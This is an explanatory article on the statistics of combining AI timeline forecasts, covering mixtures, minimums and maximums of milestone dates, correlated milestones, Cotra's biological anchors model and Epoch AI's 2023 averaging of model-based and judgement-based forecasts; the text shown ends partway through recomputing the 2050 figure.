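# Combining AI timeline forecasts when there are several models or several milestones

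## Mixtures, minimums and maximums of dates

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which is a stated capability or effect on the world. One milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in several ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the definition can move the expected date by decades.

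People who want a date to plan around rarely have a single forecast. They may have several models of the same event, or forecasts of several events that all matter to them, and they have to combine these into one answer. They usually do this with a mixture, a minimum or a maximum. All three take the same kind of input, so it is easy to choose the wrong one, and the results can differ widely. From the same pair of forecasts, a mixture can give a 45% chance for a given year, a minimum 72% and a maximum 18%.

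### Reading a timeline distribution

A single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so most careful forecasts give a timeline distribution, which is a probability distribution over the date the milestone arrives. It is easiest to write this as a cumulative probability, F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. For example, F(2035) = 0.6 means a 60% chance of arrival by 2035. F(t) never falls over time, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. The chance of arrival between two dates is the difference between their cumulative probabilities. If F(2035) = 0.6 and F(2040) = 0.75, the chance of arrival between 2035 and 2040 is 15%.

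The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. People quote it more than any other number, but it doesn't show how spread out the forecast is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a forecast of transformative AI that the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2020, with a median of 2052 and a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she gave a median of 2040 and a 15% chance by 2030. The median moved twelve years earlier but the 15% point moved only six, so the later forecast was also narrower, which the medians alone don't show. For this reason, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) advises giving two points on the curve when summarising a timeline distribution.

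Some curves level off before they reach 100%. The forecaster may think that the milestone might be impossible, or that a war or a permanent ban might prevent it. The gap between the plateau and 100% is the probability that the milestone never arrives. A curve that levels off at 45% has no median. Forecasters often avoid this problem by giving a conditional distribution, which shows the dates they would expect if the milestone does arrive, but these distributions are easy to misread.

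For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of AGI from April and May 2026. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

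Multiplying through by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year with an even chance is later than 2050. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points puts it at about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. The remaining 20% covers every date from 2100 onwards as well as never.

### One event or several

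Suppose timeline distribution A gives a 60% chance by 2035 and distribution B gives 30%. How a forecaster should combine them depends on what A and B are about.

The two forecasts might come from different models of the same event. Suppose both predict when AI will be able to do all the work of a software engineer. Model A extrapolates scores on programming tests, and model B extrapolates the speed at which earlier trades were automated. Since there is only one date to predict and the forecaster doesn't know which model to trust, the right way to combine the forecasts is a mixture.

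A and B might instead be two milestones, such as the AI software engineer and a robot that can do any job on a building site. Someone who would call AI transformative once either arrives needs the earlier date (the minimum), while someone who would require both needs the later date (the maximum).

The figures 60% and 30% are the same in all these cases, so they cannot determine which operation to use. Engineers who model the lifetimes of machines face the same problem. The documentation of reliability, a software package for such models, warns against choosing a model of competing causes of failure merely because it fits the data better than a single distribution, rather than because several causes are believed to be at work. The choice of operation for timelines likewise has to be based on the question being asked.

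**The mixture.** Give each model a weight equal to the credence it deserves, with the weights adding up to 1, and average the curves at every date:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Using a mixture this way is called model averaging. With equal weights on A and B, the chance by 2035 is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%. A forecaster who gives A four times as much weight as B gets 54%. The result always lies within the range of the inputs, here 30% to 60%, so a number outside that range indicates an arithmetic error. The same weighted average can combine the forecasts of several experts, though there are other pooling rules for that purpose.

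In each run of a simulation, the computer picks one model at random according to the weights and draws one date from that model's distribution only. After many thousands of runs, the dates approximate the mixture distribution, and about 45% of them fall in or before 2035.

**The minimum.** When any one milestone is enough, it is easiest to start from the chance that none has arrived. If the milestones are independent, so that news about one would not change the forecast of another, the chance that neither A nor B has arrived by 2035 is 40% × 70% = 28%. The chance that at least one has arrived is the remaining 72%. In general:

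F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t))

**The maximum.** When every milestone must arrive, independence allows the forecaster to multiply the cumulative probabilities themselves:

F(t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t)

If A and B are independent, the probability that both have arrived by the given date is 60% × 30% = 18%. In each run of a simulation, the computer draws a date for every milestone and keeps the earliest for the minimum or the latest for the maximum. The programs for a mixture and a minimum can look almost alike, but their results differ by 27 percentage points in this example.

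Reliability engineers have long used both formulas, and their version applies to AI timelines if "the component fails" is replaced with "the milestone arrives". *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency, presents the minimum as the competing risk model, in which a component can fail in several independent ways and fails as soon as one of them occurs. It presents the maximum as the parallel model, in which a system with backups fails only when its last unit does. Both formulas work for distributions of any shape, but they assume independence, which is a much safer assumption about the parts of a machine than about AI milestones. The chapter also covers intermediate rules, under which some number of the n components must fail, and these correspond to k-of-n rules for milestones.

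The three operations also give different probabilities of never. Suppose A has a 10% chance of never arriving and B has a 20% chance. An equal mixture gives a 15% chance of never. If A and B are independent, the minimum has a 2% chance of being never, because that requires both to fail to arrive, and the maximum has a 28% chance, because one failure is enough. A long list of requirements can therefore have a large probability of never being fully met, even when each requirement looks likely to be met eventually.

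### What happens to the median

The effect on medians is at least as large as the effect on the chance of arrival by a fixed year. With an exponential waiting time, the simplest kind to work with, the chance of arrival in the coming year stays the same until the milestone arrives. Suppose two milestones each have an exponential waiting time with a median of 10 years, or a chance of about 6.7% each year. The probability that a given milestone has arrived after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10).

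Suppose two milestones are independent and each has a 2^(−t/10) chance of not having arrived after t years, which gives each a median of 10 years. The chance that neither has arrived is 2^(−t/10) squared, or 2^(−t/5), which falls to a half after 5 years. NIST states the same result in terms of failure rates, which add when the first failure is decisive, so two equal rates halve the wait. For the maximum, the chance that both have arrived is (1 − 2^(−t/10)) squared, which reaches a half after about 17.7 years. An equal mixture of the two distributions is the same distribution, so its median is still 10 years. Counting from 2026, the median falls in 2031 for the minimum, 2036 for the mixture and 2043 for the maximum.

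The gap grows with the number of milestones. With ten such independent milestones, the median wait is 1 year for the first and about 39 years for the last. A forecaster whose view of each milestone stays the same could report a date in either the 2020s or the 2060s, depending on whether the question is about reaching any of them or all of them.

### Averaging the dates by mistake

A common error when computing a mixture is to draw one date from each model and average the two dates, which gives a fourth answer. A mixture instead averages the models' probabilities at each date. For two independent exponential waits, each with a median of 10 years, the mixture has a median of 10 years, but the averaged dates have a median of about 12.1 years.

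Averaging the draws distorts the spread more than the median. In the mixture, there is a 10% chance of arrival within 1.5 years and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 33 years. Averaging moves those points to 3.8 and 28 years, because an early draw from one model tends to be paired with a later draw from the other, and the extremes cancel out. This narrowing comes only from the arithmetic, and it understates the extreme outcomes that planners often most need to know about.

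The fault in averaging dates is obvious when models disagree sharply. If one model puts the event between 2028 and 2032 and another puts it between 2058 and 2062, every equal-weight average of a date from each falls between 2043 and 2047, when both models rule the event out. The mixture keeps two separate humps, and its median can jump from one to the other when the weights change. With a weight of 60% on the early model, the median lies in 2031, whereas the weighted average of the two central dates is 2042. Anyone who dislikes these jumps has a good reason to report more of the curve, but not to average the dates.

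Averaging dates fails when a forecast gives some probability to "never", because the average of 2035 and "never" is not a date. Even without a "never", very distant dates can dominate the average. Adamczewski gives an example from a large survey of AI researchers. One group of respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

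Adamczewski compared two ways of combining whole curves, which he calls vertical and horizontal. Vertical aggregation combines the probabilities that the curves give for a particular year, and doing this with a mean produces a mixture. Horizontal aggregation combines the years at which the curves reach a particular probability, such as 50%. Combining two identical curves horizontally gives the same curve back, unlike averaging dates drawn randomly from them. But a horizontal mean shares the weakness that years have a lower limit, the present, and no upper limit.

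Adding waiting times is appropriate when work towards one milestone cannot begin until another has arrived. For the pair of exponential waits above, the sum has a median of about 24 years, which is later even than the maximum. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average. One computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second computer that stays switched off until the first fails raises the chance to 81%. If both ran from launch, the system's life would be the maximum of the two lifetimes instead of their sum, and the chance would be about 70%. When two AI milestones "both have to happen", the forecaster has to decide whether the work on them runs in parallel, which calls for the maximum, or in sequence, which calls for the sum.

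### When the milestones are not independent

The figures of 72% for "either" and 18% for "both" rest on independence. Without that assumption the forecaster can still say something definite. Picture 100 equally likely futures. A arrives by 2035 in 60 of them, and B arrives by 2035 in 30. If all 30 of B's futures lie among A's 60, then at least one milestone arrives in 60 futures and both arrive in 30. If the two groups do not overlap at all, at least one arrives in 90 futures and both arrive in none. No arrangement can go beyond these extremes, so "either" lies between 60% and 90% and "both" between 0% and 30%. In symbols:

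the larger of F_A and F_B ≤ P(either) ≤ F_A + F_B, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1

F_A + F_B − 1, or 0 if that is negative ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of F_A and F_B

The bounds tighten when the chances are high. If A had an 80% chance and B a 70% chance, the futures with A and the futures with B would have to overlap, and the chance of both would be at least 50%.

The chances of "both" and "either" always add up to 60% + 30% = 90%, so any dependence that raises "both" lowers "either" by the same amount. A mixture needs no assumption about dependence, because each run uses only one model's date. The equal mixture therefore stays at 45%, half of 90%.

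AI milestones probably belong towards the end of these ranges where they arrive together, because they share so many causes. Sarma and colleagues list trends in compute (the processing power available for building and running AI systems) and capital investment among the inputs that really help predict AGI. Cheaper chips help the developers of both the software engineer and the building robot, and a collapse in funding would delay both. A licensing law for large training runs would also delay every milestone that depends on such runs. If causes like these dominate, the chance of "both" by 2035 lies between 18% and 30%, and that of "either" between 60% and 72%.

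Competition can have the opposite effect, because projects need the same chips, engineers and money, and success in one line of research can draw funds away from another. This seems unlikely to outweigh the common causes when the total supply of chips and money is growing, but a forecaster who picks two rival routes to the same goal should at least consider it.

### One shared random factor

The simplest way to put common causes into a forecast is to imagine a few possible worlds and treat the milestones as independent within each. Suppose AI progress in general is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast world, A has a 90% chance by 2035 and B has 55%. In the slow world, they have 30% and 5%. Averaged over the two worlds, A still has 60% and B still has 30%, so the separate forecasts have not changed. But the chance of both rises to 25.5%, the average of 49.5% in the fast world and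 1.5% in the slow one, and the chance of at least one drops to 64.5%.

The forecaster should calculate the probability of reaching both milestones within each world, then average the results. Averaging each milestone over the two worlds first and then multiplying gives 60% × 30% = 18% again, which ignores the dependence between the milestones. The same applies to disagreement between models. If a forecaster is unsure whether present methods of training AI will keep working, and the answer affects every milestone on the list, that doubt is a shared factor, so the whole calculation should be done separately for each answer and the results averaged at the end.

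Pace need not come in two settings. A common method uses a single random number for it. At the start of each run the computer draws one value Z from a bell curve (the standard normal distribution), with high values standing for slow progress everywhere. For each milestone i it then draws a further value Zᵢ, which stands for the luck of that milestone alone, and combines the two:

Xᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

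The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of their variation the milestones share. The computer finds the percentile of Xᵢ on the bell curve and takes the date at which Fᵢ reaches that percentile. Once every milestone has a date, it keeps the earliest or the latest, as before. Xᵢ follows the same bell curve for every ρ, so each milestone keeps its own timeline distribution, and ρ changes only the tendency of milestones to come early or late together. A cruder method multiplies every waiting time by the same random number. This also creates dependence, but it widens each milestone's distribution, so the forecaster has to correct for that.

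The milestones are independent at ρ = 0. At ρ = 1, all of them fall at the same percentile of their own distributions in any given run, and the results reach the bounds for complete overlap. The table shows how an intermediate ρ affects the two examples, alongside the range possible if nothing is known about dependence.

| | Independent (ρ = 0) | Half shared (ρ = 0.5) | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
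| Chance of A or B by 2035 | 72% | about 65% | 60–90% |
| Chance of A and B by 2035 | 18% | about 25% | 0–30% |
| Median wait for the first of two 10-year milestones | 5 years | about 6 years | 4–10 years |
| Median wait for the last of two 10-year milestones | 17.7 years | about 15 years | 10–20 years |

Shared causes pull the first and last dates towards each other. Ignoring them makes the forecast for "any of these" too early and the forecast for "all of these" too late. With two milestones the shift is a year or two, but it can be far larger with ten. If all ten were perfectly correlated, the median wait for the last would be 10 years, compared with 39 if they were independent.

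Each milestone arrives only once, so the forecaster can't estimate ρ from repeated trials and has to choose a value, then check how much the result changes with other values. A shared factor also doesn't cover every kind of dependence. For example, an AI system that can do a software engineer's work could help write the control software for the building robot, so the arrival of A would bring B forward. To represent that, a simulation has to draw A's date first and then raise B's chances from that date on.

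## A mixture of hypotheses about one event: Cotra's biological anchors

The 2052 median mentioned above came from the best-known mixture in AI forecasting, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when a developer could afford that much. Cotra defined a transformative model as a single AI model that, running in many copies, would count as transformative AI. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were still very much in flux. It became influential anyway, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that it was the biggest input to his own view of timelines, apart from his trust in other people.

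### Six estimates of one number

In 2020, nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing it. She measured this in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and assumed that developers would use the algorithms of 2020. The answer depends heavily on what counts as "training" a brain, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

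The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one brain from birth to age 32. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, learned from about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode worm, performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

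Three further anchors start from a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as a brain. The compute needed to train it is the number of operations per second, multiplied by the seconds of experience per data point and the number of data points. Cotra expected the number of data points to grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. She called the seconds per data point the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a long project may wait months. The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and the three anchors use short, medium and long horizons.

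The last is the genome anchor, which assumes a model that runs as fast as the neural networks above, has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and needs a long horizon.

The table gives Cotra's weights, with the median compute for each anchor from a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
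|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, up to 17 minutes per data point | 10³² | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 15% | 80% |
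| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% | 100% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she said that other people's could reasonably differ. She set some of them by estimating how likely it was that an anchor's compute or less would be enough. Her estimates were about 90% for the evolution anchor and 80% for the long-horizon anchor. She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because a model that learns over hours or days should manage much more valuable tasks than one that learns over seconds or minutes.

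Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a low weight because, if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. For the same reason, she adjusted each anchor's distribution. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and under 5% of the others'.

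### From compute to a date

Converting compute requirements into dates uses the mixture formula from the previous section. Fᵢ(t) is the probability, under anchor i, that a developer can afford the required compute by date t.

Three trends make the curves rise. In Epoch AI's summary of her assumptions, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

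These trends can be combined roughly as follows. AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, the medium-horizon anchor's median run would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020. If the price of compute and the amount required both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls fourfold in that time and reaches $400 billion, or 1% of a $40 trillion economy, after about 24 years. So half of the medium-horizon distribution becomes affordable in the mid-2040s, and the anchor then adds 15 percentage points to the total, half of its 30% weight. By that time, most of the distribution under the cheaper anchors is affordable too, but much less of it is under the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

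Cotra combined all the anchors and got about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

These are dates when someone could afford to train the model, and training it would take more time. Cotra thought the calculation overstated the chance of very early dates, because obstacles such as regulation could get in the way. She also thought it understated the chance of late ones, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that didn't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

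### The median and the early years

The median requirement in this mixture is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because the running total passes 50% inside the medium-horizon anchor. The weighted average of the six anchors' medians, using Cotra's weights and leaving out "none of these", is about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much. The evolution anchor supplies almost all of that average despite its weight of 10%.

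Averaging the exponents does better, giving 3.5 × 10³⁴, but only because the low and high anchors happen to balance. If Cotra had underestimated the computation in evolution by a factor of 10,000, correcting the error would raise the average exponent by 0.44 and nearly triple the estimate. The mixture's median would barely move, because nearly all of the evolution anchor's probability already lay above it.

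The median date therefore depends mostly on the middle anchors, while the probability of early dates depends on the anchors that require the least compute. An anchor can add at most its own weight to the total probability, so the lifetime anchor accounts for at most 5 percentage points of the 8% chance by 2030. The rest must come mainly from the lower part of the short-horizon distribution.

Suppose that 60% of the lifetime anchor's distribution is affordable by 2030. Moving 10 points of weight from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor then raises the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 8% to about 14%. Moving those points to the long-horizon anchor instead changes almost nothing in 2030, because neither a run of 10³⁷ FLOP nor one of 10⁴¹ would be affordable by then. One reader of Cotra's report considered a requirement 10 to 100 times the lifetime anchor's starting figure, kept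 her other assumptions, and estimated by eye about a 50% chance by 2035. Two people who agree about chips, algorithms and budgets can therefore have very different forecasts for the next ten years if they disagree about the lifetime anchor's weight, which Cotra set at 5%.

### When the weights can be used this way

The hypotheses in a mixture must be mutually exclusive, and their weights must cover every case, but their predictions may overlap. For example, a requirement of 10³³ FLOP is compatible with the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. This overlap is not a problem as long as the forecaster weights each anchor by the probability that it is the right account of the requirement.

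Cotra met the coverage condition by putting 10% on "none of these", which she treated as no transformative AI this century. Dropping that case and scaling up the other weights would raise the chance by 2050 from 47% to 52%. She thought a weight nearer 25% was defensible, which would instead lower the chance by 2050 to 39% and the chance by 2100 to 65%. The median would move about a decade later with no change to the six anchors themselves.

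The discussion of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review by David Roodman, describes another way to combine several distributions for one quantity. If two estimates follow bell curves, one can average their centres, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. The combined curve is narrower than either. For the exponents 28 and 41, each with a standard deviation of 5, the combined curve has a centre of 34.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.5.

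That would be right for two independent measurements of the same thing, each correct apart from random error. But someone who thinks either the lifetime or the evolution anchor is right usually thinks the other is wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the anchors' disagreement is no reason to become more confident in a number between them.

### Are the anchors alternative routes?

Learning as a child does and searching as evolution did look like two ways of building an AI. If several such ways would work, developers will use the cheapest, so the forecaster should take the minimum across them. Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) gives this reading some support. Byrnes assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, so he sees no reason to expect the two to need the same amounts of data. A brain-like algorithm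 would then be a separate way of building an AI.

Taking the minimum of the six anchors' compute requirements, instead of mixing them, would greatly change the forecast. If all six anchors described methods that work, the median requirement could be no higher than the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP, about three million times less than the medium-horizon figure. A 10²⁸ FLOP training run would have cost about $100 billion at the 2020 price.

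The reply is that the anchors are rival estimates of one unknown quantity. Cotra asked which of them best describes the minimum compute that would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020, so she had already allowed for developers choosing the method that needs the least compute. She also counted an anchor as right whenever the successful training run's compute fell in its range, whatever the method. So if Byrnes's algorithm exists and needs little compute, the lifetime anchor is right, and a forecaster who believes him should give it more than 5%. Taking a minimum as well would count the advantage of the most compute-efficient method twice.

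I find no fault in the reply as far as it goes, but it depends on the weights answering the right question.

The question "would this much compute be enough?" gives very different numbers, the running totals in the table (5%, 25%, 35%, 65%, 80% and 90%). If 10³² FLOP would be enough, then so would 10⁴¹. All six answers can be "yes" at once, so their probabilities, which add up to 300%, can't serve as the weights of a mixture. A forecaster who scaled them down to 100% would give the evolution anchor the largest weight, 30%, and would get a median near 10³⁷ FLOP.

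The objection has more force when applied to routes that Cotra left out, such as a method discovered after 2020 that does not build on large neural networks. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a change like this. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reads Yudkowsky's argument as an "either/or" in which transformative AI comes before the 2050s either because present methods succeed early or because people find new ones in the meantime. That argument does call for a minimum, taken over Cotra's whole distribution and the dates for the other routes. Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that the report explicitly did not make. These were about how transformative AI would be developed and how the report's compute estimates relate to an all-things-considered forecast, meaning a final judgement that also allows for what a model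 leaves out.

### The 2022 revision

In 2020, Cotra's own judgement was close to the model's output. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that other ways of thinking about the question had given her little reason to depart from the model's output. Her 2022 forecast had a median of 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050.

Her three main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, better prospects for training on short horizons, and faster progress than she had expected. Possible regulation and the size of the investment required were reasons for a later forecast. The second of her three reasons amounts to moving weight towards an anchor that requires less compute. Her new 35% probability by 2036 equals the combined 2020 weight of the three anchors that require the least compute. With the old weights, the forecast would reach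 35% only if all three were certain to be affordable by 2036 or the medium-horizon anchor made up the difference.

Cotra has since shortened her timelines again. In a later forum comment, she implies about a 25% chance of a substantially weaker milestone than transformative AI by 2028, and 50% by 2031 or 2032. These probabilities are roughly five times what the 2020 model gave for those years, but the two aren't directly comparable because the milestones differ.

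### Which inputs proved wrong

Alexander compared the report's assumptions with what had happened by 2026. He drew on John Crox's 2025 assessment, based on Epoch AI data, of a successor model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023. The spending and price trends had held up fairly well. Cotra had not accounted for developers training for longer, which also added compute. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra and Davidson had expected to improve by about 30% a year. Crox's figure was 200%.

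Together, the assumptions implied that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured growth was 10.7-fold. At a steady 3.6-fold, going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP takes about 21 years, until 2041, and at 10.7-fold it takes 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041, partly because she expected growth to slow as spending approached its limit. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got 2030, whereas Davidson got 2043.

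Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study that found the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because researchers could work directly on the image benchmark, and nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching an old classifier was an easy task, so even 68% a year would have been far too low.

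The anchors mattered less than the critics had expected. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He also argues that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, since AI systems already complete tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's horizon is the experience needed per data point in training, and she thought a model trained on short horizons might carry its skills over to longer tasks.

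Alexander's conclusion that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible goes further than the evidence on inputs. The growth rates are measured, but the 2030 date still comes from a model, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave 2050 for a demanding definition of AGI.

Cotra spread her probability over 13 orders of magnitude of required compute, yet the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that Alexander now treats as the middle of the debate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had said that one cause was the model's use of single values, rather than distributions, for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. An error in that rate shifts every anchor in the same direction, so spreading the weights over more anchors does not protect against it. Treating the rate as an uncertain factor shared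 by all the anchors, as in the example of fast and slow worlds, would have put more probability on early dates.

Another possible protection is to average the report's forecast with forecasts from models built on different inputs. A review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* argued against this and recommended that people adjust Cotra's model for whatever they think it leaves out. In 2022, staff at Epoch AI averaged five models, including Cotra's, and gave hers half of the total weight.

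## Choosing an averaging rule: Epoch AI's average of ten forecasts

Staff at Epoch AI averaged those five models for a review of AI timelines published in January 2023. The review also covered five judgement-based forecasts, which the staff averaged with a different rule. The forecasts are now outdated because they rest on what forecasters believed in 2022, but anyone combining several forecasts still has to choose between the two rules.

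Two of the models estimate in detail what building the technology would require. One is Cotra's biological anchors, and the other dates whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain in software) by when the last of its requirements will be met. The remaining three use broad historical rates. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats past AI research as a series of failed trials and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed. The insights-based model extends the past rate of important discoveries in AI. The phase transitions model counts how many times the world economy doubled between earlier leaps to better modes of production.

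The judgements came from a 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers, 314 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, eight members of Samotsvety (a team with a strong record in forecasting contests), and Cotra and Karnofsky personally. The judgements did not all concern the same milestone. Samotsvety's milestone was a system that can pass for human under hostile questioning, against a top-5% human who has access to experts. Because the milestones differed, Epoch AI warned readers to take the averages with extra caution.

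Eight staff members weighted the forecasts. They weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For judgements, they considered how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The published weights are averages of the eight people's weights.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
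|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models, average of probabilities** | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
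| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgements, geometric mean of odds** | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The two medians are 44 years apart. In a comment on *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), the forum post that announced the review, Vasco Grilo asked how much weight each type of forecast should get. Averaging the models with the judgements would be a mistake, because the judgements already draw on the models. Cotra and Karnofsky both relied on the biological anchors model, which the other forecasters could also read. Epoch AI described the models as roughly a way to form a prior, or starting view, and the judgements as roughly what people believe after considering everything else.

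### Curves fitted to a few points

Most of the forecasts gave probabilities for only a few dates, such as 47% by 2050. Epoch AI filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each forecast. This is a skewed distribution used for waiting times. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a forecast's probabilities but will usually miss a third. Its cumulative probability also eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't include a chance that the event never happens.

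Karnofsky's forecast shows how much the shape of a fitted curve can add to what a forecaster said. He gave more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI's staff fitted a gamma curve to the last two points and ignored the first. The curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030. This is consistent with his "more than 10%", but the 24% comes from the curve rather than from him. If his figure for 2030 were 8% instead, the combined judgement for that year, calculated from the table, would fall from about 24% to 21%. Epoch AI warned that it expected the curve to miss important parts of his view.

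### Probabilities for models, odds for people

Epoch AI used the mixture for the models. Each model starts from different assumptions, and its weight represents the probability that those assumptions hold. As with Cotra's anchors, the sets of assumptions have to be mutually exclusive and cover every case. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 makes the five sets appear to cover every case, even if someone doubts all five models.

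The judgements were all-things-considered forecasts. Someone who has already weighed several models isn't proposing one set of assumptions that is either right or wrong. For these forecasts the staff followed what they called forecasting best practice and took the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 75% is odds of 3 and 20% is odds of 1/4. The rule multiplies the odds together, with the weights as exponents, and converts the result back into a probability:

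O(t) = O₁(t)^w₁ × O₂(t)^w₂ × … × Oₙ(t)^wₙ

F(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. It gives much more influence to probabilities near 0% or 100% than averaging the probabilities does. If one forecaster gives 50% and another 1%, the average probability is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If the second forecaster lowers the 1% to 0.01%, the average hardly changes, at 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds now gives 1%. A forecaster who says exactly 0% makes the pooled result 0%, whatever the others say.

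### Recomputing the figure for 2050

The table is enough to check what the choice of rule did to the forecast for 2050. For the models, the weighted average of the probabilities is

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% = 28.9%

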